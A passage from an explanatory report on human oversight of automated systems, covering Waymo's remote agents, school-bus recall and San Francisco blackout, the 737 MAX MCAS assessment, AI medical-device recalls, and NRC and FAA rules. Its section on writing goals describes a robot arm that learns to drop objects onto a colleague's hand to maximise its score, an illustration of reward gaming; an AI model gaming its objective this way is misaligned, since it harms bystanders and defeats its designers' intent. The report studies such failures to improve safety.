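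The wording of the question may have made matters worse. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and an agent who was sure of neither might still have picked it. A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing instead of keeping it waiting a little longer. A designer could therefore let any agent hold the car but require two to release it. That would help less than it appears if both agents looked at the same poor image, just as a second operator relying on the same alarm is given little credit in a chemical plant.

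### The recall and what followed it

A different fault, in the software, had caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses since the previous September. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

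Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, found the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

Austin's school district reported five more school-bus incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo nevertheless believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents came after the update.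 Waymo responded that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Both statements could be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter.

NHTSA still has to establish what caused those later incidents. Better prediction of the bus's movements would not have prevented the violation on 12 January, nor would better agent training have prevented the ones in September. Counting the buses passed is therefore not enough to determine whether prediction or training needs improvement.

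### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But as a precaution dating from Waymo's early days, a car sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote agent before crossing. This had worked well in smaller power cuts.

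Waymo describes what happened next in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a spike and formed a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

City officials later described a much larger disruption, saying at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled, according to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. The figure may count some cars more than once, since it is about half of the fleet that Waymo reported for all its cities two months after the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires,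 including the one at the substation.

The backlog is also evidence that agents are in the loop. At some of those crossings, cars stood still because they needed an agent's answer before they could proceed. If agents had only been available to correct the cars, a shortage of agents would have left the cars moving without correction.

That matters for the companies' safety case. Waymo considers its cars Level 4. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without help, while a Level 3 car relies on a person to take over when prompted. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, might more properly count as Level 3. The agent would then be part of the car's fallback, which the companies deny. Smith would like the definition of a safe stop to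 include a minimum standard for where and how the car may stop.

### How many agents are enough

A simple calculation shows how a workforce that seems more than large enough can fall behind on requests within minutes. The numbers of agents and cars are close to Waymo's, but the request rates and handling time are invented for illustration.

Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Each agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 8,400. The fleet has 3,000 cars on the road.

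| | Ordinary hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car per hour | 1 | 4 |
| Requests per hour, whole fleet | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of capacity | 36% | 143% |
| Requests waiting after 15 minutes | Almost none | 900 |
| Wait for a new request | Almost none | 6.4 minutes |

In the blackout, requests exceed the agents' capacity of 8,400 an hour by 3,600, so 900 pile up in a quarter of an hour. A new request then waits 6.4 minutes (900 ÷ 8,400 of an hour) for an agent. Even if demand returned to normal at once, the agents would take another ten minutes to clear the queue.

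On an ordinary day, the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. One car meets a badly parked van while another finds a door left open, so their requests are spread out over time. On average, 25 agents are busy at any moment, and chance alone would rarely push that number above 40, so 70 agents seem like more than an ordinary day requires. In a blackout, however, every car in the area requests the same help at once, and keeping up would take 100 agents.

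Such an event barely changes average demand. Ten blackout hours in a year would raise the yearly average from 3,000 requests an hour to about 3,010. A manager who based staffing on the average, or on the falling number of requests per mile that Waymo describes, could cut the workforce every year and have no warning before the next blackout.

The example overstates the problem in one respect, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send new requests from other junctions. If each waiting car stood still, a little under 600 cars would be stuck after 15 minutes instead of 900, and the number would level off at about 900, nearly a third of the fleet. In other respects the example understates the problem. Waymo's agents are allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified for, so not all 70 could help. Stopped cars also create work by blocking others. Smith noticed robotaxis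 obstructing one another in pictures of the blackout, and points out that agents may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would be expensive, and most of the extra agents would have nothing to do for the rest of the year. Companies can instead reduce the demand for help. Waymo now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with fewer requests. In the example, halving requests during the blackout to two per car per hour would bring demand down to 71% of capacity, and no lasting queue would form. But people would then check fewer crossings, so the software would have to be right more often by itself. Zoox tracks how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had also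 begun to sort operational problems by priority, but it would not reveal its ratio of agents to cars or when it would have more capacity.

### When the car does not ask

Remote assistance that a car must request cannot help when the car's software fails to notice a problem. Events on California's freeways in November 2026 suggest that this is a serious limitation.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard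 to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department based this finding on the cars repeatedly entering construction zones despite corrective measures after similar incidents in May.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before lifting the ban, the department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

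Waymo had recalled its software over construction zones earlier in the year. The NHTSA notice for that recall describes a car that could enter a closed zone and "continue driving at speed". A car that had recognised an ambiguous situation and was waiting for advice would not do this. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, so an agent would have had no reason to look. Constant watching would bring back the vigilance decrement and complacency, and with 43 cars to each agent it would hardly be possible. The better remedy is for the software to detect more reliably when it needs help. Until it does, someone on the road may be the first person to notice that a car is in difficulty.

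### Work that passes to outsiders

The patrol officer on Interstate 280 did what a supervising driver would have done in a test car. He did not work for Waymo and could not reach its controls, so he used his own vehicle.

Firefighters and police have also taken on roadside recovery. In the San Francisco blackout they moved at least two of the stalled cars, and emergency workers who phoned Waymo were delayed by the same surge that had overwhelmed the agents. One response took almost an hour. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, which helps them but also reflects how much the company expects to need them. At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relies too heavily on first responders. Smith describes emergency services in San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles.

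After a crash, an empty car can stop and a remote agent can phone for an ambulance, but neither can help an injured child in person. Parents, passers-by or the first officer to arrive must do that. Passengers take over a smaller part of the driver's work by noticing when something is wrong. Tesla's riders can call an operator over a two-way audio link, and the operator may not know about the problem until they call.

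In Austin, the school district ended up monitoring Waymo's cars. Cameras on its buses recorded the cars driving past while the buses were stopped, and by late November 2025 its staff had documented 19 cases. The district could detect and report the violations, but only Waymo could stop the cars, so the district asked the company to keep them off the road while pupils were boarding and leaving buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. According to a district official quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, Waymo "refused to cease operations" during those hours.

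## Human decisions in design, data and maintenance

A remote agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, which sent one car past the bus. Engineers made the software change that led to Waymo's school-bus recall, putting a fault into more than 3,000 cars weeks before the first known violation.

Automation often moves a judgement from the person acting to a designer working in advance. A driver at a red light decides on the spot whether to go, and she will probably go if the signal is broken or a police officer waves her through. IET considers what happens when a designer has to make that decision beforehand. The seemingly complete rule "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light" would leave the car stuck at the broken signal and make it disobey the officer, so the designer has to anticipate such exceptions.

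A mistake in a decision made in advance also affects every machine that relies on that decision. If two operators each misread a gauge one time in ten, independently of each other, both will misread it one time in a hundred. But if two controllers have the same wrong pressure limit, both will be wrong every time. Engineers sometimes build the backup differently because an identical copy gives no protection against a mistake in the original.

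### Writing the goal

The IET gives "the task is complete when the object is placed in this area" as an example of an incomplete goal. It becomes a problem when an engineer turns it into a score for a robot arm. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries movements, receives a score for each attempt, and learns to repeat those that score well. Suppose it gets 10 points when an overhead camera detects the object inside the area, and loses half a point for every second it takes.

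| Movement | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the object gently | 6 s | 7 |
| Drops it from a height | 4 s | 8 |
| Drops it onto a colleague's hand inside the area | 4 s | 8 |

The robot arm learns to drop objects. The engineer notices the breakages and deducts 5 points whenever a sensor in the table registers a hard knock, so dropping the object on the table now scores only 3. But a hand cushions the fall, so dropping the object on a hand still scores 8, and the correction has made that the highest-scoring movement available. The arm will learn this only if its training includes hands, but an arm that has learned nothing about hands is hardly safer.

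The person who writes the goal has to know what a worker would take for granted, especially what must never happen. The score is calculated from that goal, so it will look excellent even if the goal is wrong, and somebody has to watch the arm at work to find the mistake. IET also suggests a separate layer of fixed rules around the learned behaviour. One such rule could stop the arm from letting go above a certain height, but a person has to think of that rule too.

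### Data and thresholds

Another of IET's examples is an autonomous truck that is supposed to detect people nearby. If it earns a reward for each person it detects, it may learn to seek people out. An engineer could instead train it on labelled pictures, but that would bring other people's judgements into the system.

The labellers must know what counts as a person, for instance whether to include a cyclist or someone half hidden behind a pallet. Whoever chooses the pictures must know what the truck will encounter in service. IET warns that a model trained only on side views of cars would probably not recognise a car from the front. It also repeats an anecdote about a program that was meant to identify fish but had learned to identify the fingers holding them.

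These mistakes can stay hidden when the same team prepares the test pictures. If the team didn't think of crouching mechanics, the truck may be unable to detect them and still pass every test. IET therefore recommends separate teams for development and testing. Cleaning the data can also do harm, because analysts often remove unusual cases, which may be the dangerous ones in a safety-related system.

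Someone also has to decide how closely an object must resemble a person before the truck brakes. In an invented example, the truck's software scores each object's resemblance from 0 to 100, and in a year 1,000 people and 100,000 harmless objects, such as shadows and flapping tarpaulins, come into the truck's path.

| Brakes at a score of | People it fails to brake for | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
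| 20 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 5 | 500 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 |

Whoever sets the threshold needs to know how much worse it is to miss a person than to stop needlessly, and how often each mistake will happen. At a threshold of 20, needless stops annoy the yard manager five or six times a day, whereas a threshold of 80 may cause no injury for a year, since most people who walk in front of a truck get out of its way. Complaints will therefore tend to lead people to raise the threshold. The Uber car in the Tempe crash had a one-second delay before emergency braking, which was also a response to false alarms.

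### Validated conditions and tests

Before the truck enters service, someone sets the conditions for which it is validated, for example a dry yard in daylight at up to 15 km/h. That person must know how the yard really operates, including the night shift and the contractors who take short cuts. Outside these conditions, the truck may brake for some people and not for others without giving any sign of trouble. The mistake in setting the conditions may then come to light through a near miss that nobody can reproduce in the test yard.

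A tester must know how much a run of successful tests proves. If a system fails with probability p each time it has to act, it will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p, that probability has to be under 5%, which requires roughly

n = 3 / p

The pressure vessel's valve is allowed to fail once in 150 demands, and showing that it meets this target takes about 450 tests without a failure, which is feasible. The strictest targets IET quotes from safety standards are one failure in 100,000 demands, or one dangerous failure in a billion hours for a system that works continuously. Showing that a system meets the first would take 300,000 tests without a failure. The second would take 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure, equivalent to 1,000 trucks running day and night for about 340 years.

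IET therefore thinks testing alone is unlikely to prove an AI system safe enough for such uses. For ordinary software, engineers add an analysis that traces each part of the program back to a requirement. They often cannot do this for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from its data. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A tester who leaves out the night shift will get a reassuring result that does not reflect how the yard runs.

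### Drift and updates

A system that worked correctly when it entered service can start making errors even if nobody changes it. Engineers call this drift when incoming data come to differ from the training data because the seasons change, a lens ages or an attacker feeds in misleading inputs. Drift is also fairly common elsewhere in AI. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a study of 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, attributes about 7% of the incidents to a mismatch between users' queries and the documents available to answer them.

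People who monitor for drift need to know what normal data look like and why the data might change. Suppose the truck's needless stops fall from 500 a year to 300. The yard may be tidier, or the camera may be so dirty that the truck now misses people as well as tarpaulins. The remedy also depends on the cause, because retraining the model on pictures from a dirty lens, or on an attacker's data, could make things worse.

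The person who approves an update needs to know which safety functions depend on the part that changed and which hardware versions are in use. IET mentions the simple mistake of downloading a configuration meant for another machine. A bad update typically shows up as new failures after a certain date, sometimes in functions nobody meant to change. *Physical AI* (2026), on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends testing the affected safety functions, releasing the update in stages and keeping a way to restore the old version.

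If a system learns while it operates, nobody has a chance to approve each change. IET regards this as incompatible with conventional safety standards, which require a changed system to be reassessed before it returns to service. Vatn and Myklebust (2026) point out in *Human factors in the age of AI* that testing with users no longer has a clear end, even when engineers retrain a model offline. They want AI specialists to keep working with users for as long as the system is in service, rather than only during design.

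### The assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these pushed the nose up when the wing already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps in, and a high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to trigger it. The pilots could reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

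Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. Its assumption about pilots entered the assessment in four steps:

1. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed this, and Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models.
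2. It had pilots try the failure in a simulator, by moving the tail as MCAS would. They felt heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping.
3. It rated the hazard "major", a category less severe than "hazardous" and "catastrophic".
4. That rating determined how strict the requirements for the supporting equipment had to be.

In the simulator, Boeing reproduced the movement of the tail but not the faulty angle sensor that could cause it, so the test left out the other warnings the fault would have set off. Boeing repeated the assessment after expanding MCAS in 2016 and kept the same rating.

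On three flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading. Each time, the control column shook to warn of a stall, alerts showed conflicting speed readings and conflicting altitude readings, and the plane's nose kept going down.

| Flight | Gap between the sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered several movements, cut off the electric trim, restored it, then cut it off for good | Landed |
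| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | 189 died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Cut off the trim with the nose still heavy; it apparently came back on, and MCAS acted again | 157 died |

The assumption had some basis, since two of the three crews did find the cut-off switches. But none responded as promptly as Boeing had assumed, and all three responded differently. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying that the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It based this on preliminary accident reports and did not analyse the pilots' actions in full, so its findings concern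 the assessment more than the crews.

In its fix, Boeing also decided in advance when MCAS would act. According to Shepardson (2019), an FAA official told Congress that the new MCAS would not operate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would normally act only once. The sensors differed by far more than that on all three flights, so the new rule would have kept MCAS from activating.

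### How often incidents trace to development

Counts of AI incidents rarely separate design, testing and maintenance. Recall records for medical devices come closest, because American manufacturers have to give a reason for every recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices.

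| Recorded cause | Recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
| Design or control of processes | 22 | 14% |
| Changes to software, processes, labels or suppliers | 11 | 7% |
| Use error | 2 | 1% |
| Still under investigation | 37 | 23% |
| Other | 9 | 6% |

Software and device design account for half of these recalls, or 65% if cases still under investigation are excluded. For all devices that reached the market by the same route, the share is 22%. Testing is not listed as a separate cause, but a design error that reaches a hospital was also missed in testing. Chen and colleagues also trace many recalls to unstated assumptions, for example in a diagnostic threshold.

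However, recalls probably understate users' mistakes. Manufacturers recall products to remove or correct them, so a nurse's mistake that calls for better training may never lead to a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined problems reported from hospitals as well as recalls, and found a different pattern. Of 903 AI-enabled devices, 43 had been recalled. Among these, usage problems were the most common, reported for 12 devices, followed by problems with how the software ran (11) and with its output (10).

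The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because the usage category includes failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected. That expectation can itself be the designer's mistake, as it was at Boeing. Ren and colleagues also found that 7.8% of devices with no clinical study before approval were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. This is consistent with weak testing letting errors through, although the gap shrank and became uncertain once they allowed for other differences between the devices.

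Outside medicine the evidence is thinner. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,256 incidents in the public AI Incident Database, 286 of them at work. The researchers could match 214 of the workplace incidents to particular tasks, and in 179 they blamed a mismatch between the AI's traits and what workers wanted, such as a basic system where workers would have preferred a precise one. They held developers responsible for about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks. But they used a language model to identify the causes from news stories, and they inferred developers' responsibility from a survey of 197 developers' preferences, not from records of how the failed systems were built. Few of the tasks had much to do with physical safety.

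The database does not help much with this question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that it records the stage at which an incident occurred, and a design error usually causes an incident long after someone makes it. News reports also miss many incidents. There is good evidence that design is the most common recorded cause of medical device recalls, but these counts do little to settle the question for cars, aircraft and chemical plants.

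### Whether errors made in advance are easier to manage

A defender of automation can accept all this and reply that human error is best dealt with during development. A designer has weeks to think, colleagues can check the work, and one correction repairs every copy, whereas no single update can correct the errors of tired drivers. This seems right for a known software fault with a clear cause.

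Time to think helps less when everyone shares the same wrong assumption. Boeing assessed MCAS twice, without the time pressure pilots face in the cockpit, but the second assessment used the same kind of test as the first and reached the same conclusion. Reviewers need different information as well as more time. In this case, a simulator session with all the warnings switched on would have provided it.

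A correction also comes only after someone has found the fault, and until then every machine has it. Suppose a design error causes one accident in every 10,000 machine-days, and engineers need 60 days after the first accident to find the cause and update every machine.

| Machines in use | Average wait for the first accident | Further accidents before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 days | 0.06 |
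| 1,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 hours | 600 |

A large fleet exposes the error sooner but does more harm before the correction arrives, unless its owner takes the machines out of service. Sixty days may be optimistic. The second 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the first, and the corrected software was not ready eleven months after the first crash. For the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the median time from approval to recall was 458 days.

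Finding the cause can take much of that time. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 robotics bugs in which failures often involved several communicating components, even when the fix was in a single file. A correction sent to every copy at once can also spread a new mistake to all of them, so a cautious engineer releases it in stages, which is slower. Worn brakes and faulty sensors still need a mechanic at each machine.

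### Choosing what to prove

Formal verification is a way to avoid the 340 years of testing. An engineer writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, instead of testing a sample of inputs. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

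A small separate program, the proof checker, examines each step of the AI's proof and rejects the proof if it is invalid, so people don't have to trust the AI's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because it will have to try again.

The checker cannot establish whether the property was the right one to prove. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful, but the proof does not cover longer inputs or show that the programs give correct answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They have a commercial interest in this claim because they work for a company that sells verification, but the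 pressure vessel example supports it. An engineer might prove that the controller always orders the valve to open within two seconds of a reading of 2.6 bar. If the sensor sticks at 2.0 bar, the proof still holds, but the vessel may burst because the controller never receives that reading.

An AI model can suggest properties too, and trying to state them precisely often exposes a gap in the design. Someone who knows the plant still has to say which failures matter. On the flights that crashed, MCAS worked as designed when it received a high sensor reading. Proving that the software matched its specification would not have tested the assumption about the pilots.

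## What regulators still require people to do

Boeing assumed in its assessment of MCAS that pilots would act, and the FAA's guidance allowed that assumption. A regulator can avoid it by requiring a company to prove that safety does not depend on anyone acting, or it can require a qualified person who is able to act and regulate that person's training and health. Designers face much the same choice between a safe state and a human fallback, but a regulator's rules also have to cover machines that don't exist yet.

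The United States has no federal standards of either kind for remote assistance to driverless cars. Regulators of reactors, drones, airliners and industrial machines have made more progress, and all of them still leave some work to people.

### Reactors designed to need no help

In an ordinary American nuclear plant, a licensed operator has to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Federal rules require at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift when one reactor is operating. These operators change the reactor's power, respond to alarms and follow emergency procedures when something breaks.

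Part 53, a new set of NRC rules, gives developers another way to get a reactor licensed. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, effective 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026). The older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so other designs needed exemptions. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes the new framework, the first since 1989, as open to any reactor technology.

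Part 53, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires each applicant to submit a function allocation rather than fixing the size of the crew. The allocation must show how the plant assigns its safety functions to human action, automation, active safety features (such as a pump), passive ones (such as cooling by natural air flow) or inherent characteristics (such as a fuel whose reaction slows as it heats up). Function allocation used to appear only in guidance. In its answers to public comments, the NRC (2026) explains that it made this a requirement because it needs the information to understand the operators' role and judge a staffing plan.

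A plant must keep individually licensed operators if it depends on people to limit an accident. These operators have a medical examination every two years, take a new examination at least every 24 months and renew their licences every six years. These requirements do not apply to a plant that qualifies as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" by meeting all five criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). In these criteria, a "credited" action is one that the safety analysis relies on.

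1. **Safety limits.** The plant stays within the NRC's limits, including those on radiation doses, without any credited human action to limit an accident.
2. **Risk assessment.** An analysis of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be gives acceptable results without human action.
3. **Function allocation.** No function required for safety relies on credited human action.
4. **Human error.** No credible mistake, whether a wrong action or a failure to act, can disable the safety features. Nor would an equipment failure credibly require someone to operate them by hand.
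5. **Defence in depth.** The plant has enough independent layers of protection without any important human action.

The criterion on human error is stricter than the others because it covers wrong actions as well as failures to act. Suppose the pressure vessel's relief valve opens by itself, but a technician can close a second valve beneath it for a test and forget to reopen it. Nobody needs to act in an emergency, but one ordinary lapse could leave the vessel unprotected. A lock that keeps the second valve open while the vessel is under pressure would be the kind of engineered protection the criterion allows.

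One commenter wanted the NRC to add digital software and controls to the accepted ways of meeting this criterion. The NRC refused because it wants highly robust protection, such as inherent features or specially engineered safeguards. Elsewhere in the document, it lets applicants use automation to meet the criteria. These positions are compatible if software may operate a safety feature but may not be its only protection against human mistakes. A developer of a heavily computerised plant might still want a clearer statement.

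The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, asked for a time limit. It suggested seven days without operator action in one place and 72 hours in another, because new designs leave much more time before an accident becomes serious. The NRC called a fixed limit arbitrary. It wants proof that the plant reaches a defined end state without credited human action. This seems right, since a reactor that is safe for 72 hours and then overheats unless someone refills a tank still depends on human action. But three days is enough time to bring in help, and a rule that treats such a plant like one needing action within minutes gives designers little reward for providing the extra time.

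### What the operators still do

People who work the controls of a self-reliant plant are "generally licensed reactor operators". They do not apply to the NRC one by one, because the rule itself licenses anyone who holds such a job and meets its conditions, including training and an examination. The eCFR lists eight things they must be qualified to do:

- carry out administrative tasks, including checks that equipment is fit for use
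- control maintenance and changes to the plant's configuration
- keep radioactive releases within limits
- understand plant data and evaluate emergency conditions
- start a reactor shutdown
- send out and direct operations and maintenance staff
- carry out their part of the emergency plan
- notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities.

Only the shutdown involves controlling the reactor directly. Most of the other work is maintenance, dispatch and emergency response, much like the office and roadside work that supports driverless taxis.

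The company must also have enough of these operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. When workers load fuel into a reactor that is shut down, an operator must supervise them and have no other duties during that time. In an emergency, the company may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately needed to protect the public and no action the conditions allow would clearly be enough. An operator must approve the departure first.

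This last duty is odd for a plant that supposedly needs no operator. The NRC's criteria cover the accidents that the applicant has analysed, and a person keeps the authority to deal with any that the applicant missed. A lapse in monitoring should do little harm if the safety analysis is right, but if it is wrong, the operator will face the emergency out of practice, as Bainbridge described.

Commenters criticized these arrangements from both sides. One commenter wanted generally licensed operators to have the same kind of licence as other operators and similar medical checks. The NRC replied that generally licensed operators are not expected to perform safety functions, so their health matters less to safety. Companies must report these operators' names every year, and drug and alcohol rules still apply.

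Another commenter argued that simulator requirements were excessive for people with no safety functions, and proposed training them like other plant staff. The NRC rejected this too, because the change would have ended its approval of the training programmes, and it considers that approval necessary for uniform licensing conditions. The Atomic Energy Act requires such conditions for everyone who operates a reactor's controls. Some of the remaining human requirements therefore come from the statute and do not depend on the reactor's engineering.

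### One operator, several sites

Part 53 does not require operators to work at a particular location. The draft required operators at self-reliant plants to be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they were, but did not require this of individually licensed operators. After a commenter pointed out that individually licensed operators might also work off site, the NRC extended the requirement to them.

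The trade body asked for a way to run several remote reactors from a central control room. The NRC answered that one person may operate comparable reactors in different places if the same company holds the licences for all of them. It refused to give people a licence for a reactor design that would be valid whoever owned the plant, because procedures, training and reporting lines differ between companies. It also turned down a request for a single manager on every shift with authority over all operations, because it thought this too restrictive for the variety of plants it expects.

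An engineer must be available to the operators for situations that procedures and training do not cover, but may work off site. The trade body objected to requiring this engineer to have a degree in engineering or physical science, or a professional engineer's licence. The NRC kept the requirement because it thinks formal study teaches the scientific principles needed to assess the cause of a novel incident. This is close to Bainbridge's argument that operators of an automated plant should be more skilled than average, although here the skilled person is an engineer whom the operators can consult remotely.

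NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May 2026, is a further proposal, for very small reactors. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* mentions design features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that the rule could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet. A regional power failure might then raise alarms at many sites at once, as the San Francisco blackout did for Waymo's agents. A reactor that really can operate on its own could wait for an operator's response much more safely than a car in a traffic lane.

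### Drones without a pilot

Since 2016, most commercial drones in the United States have flown under the FAA's Part 107 rules. The pilot must hold a certificate, fly one drone at a time and keep it in sight, sometimes with the help of observers. Flights beyond visual line of sight need an individual waiver from the FAA, which limits the use of drones for jobs such as surveying miles of flooded road.

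In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the proposal would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would oversee the safety of the whole operation and, where needed, a flight coordinator would monitor individual flights. Neither would need a traditional pilot's certificate, and the company would be responsible for training them.

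A Part 108 coordinator gives the drone high-level commands and does not steer it. Suppose a crane has gone up on a delivery route since the morning. A Part 107 pilot would see the crane and fly around it, whereas a Part 108 coordinator might tell the drone to wait or come back, and the drone would determine how. If the drone has not detected the crane and the coordinator has no picture of it, nobody will give the command.

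The FAA received more than 3,000 comments. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that industry groups and many operators objected to the loss of direct control. They argued that the change would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots.

That objection is strongest for work such as inspecting a damaged bridge, where a practised pilot may handle a gust or a loose cable better than software built for ordinary flights. It is weaker for a parcel drone several miles away. A pilot at that distance sees only what the data link delivers and has no control if the link fails, so the drone must be able to land safely by itself in any case. A person with manual control can also make things worse. The law firm reports no figures from either side on how often a remote pilot's intervention has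 prevented or caused a crash.

The proposal would also give a new duty to pilots who have nothing to do with the drone. If their aircraft do not broadcast their position electronically, they would sometimes have to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft near airports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, CSIS explains, drones would not need to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast. Pilots' associations complained to the FAA that the proposal also forbids drones to use the standard broadcast, so crewed aircraft could not detect them electronically. A crop-dusting pilot flying fast at low altitude and watching for power lines would then have to spot a small drone by eye, so the duty to prevent a collision would move to someone with a poorer chance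 of seeing the danger.

The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about right of way and electronic detection. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the agency sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July without making the contents public. According to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026, and the rule was still under review the next day. The operations supervisor and flight coordinator therefore remain proposals, and the FAA may have changed their duties.

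### Airliners keep both pilots

European rules require at least two pilots on every commercial jet flying on instruments. One flies while the other monitors, handles the radio and checks the first pilot's actions. On long flights the airline adds a third or fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns sleeping while two remain on duty.

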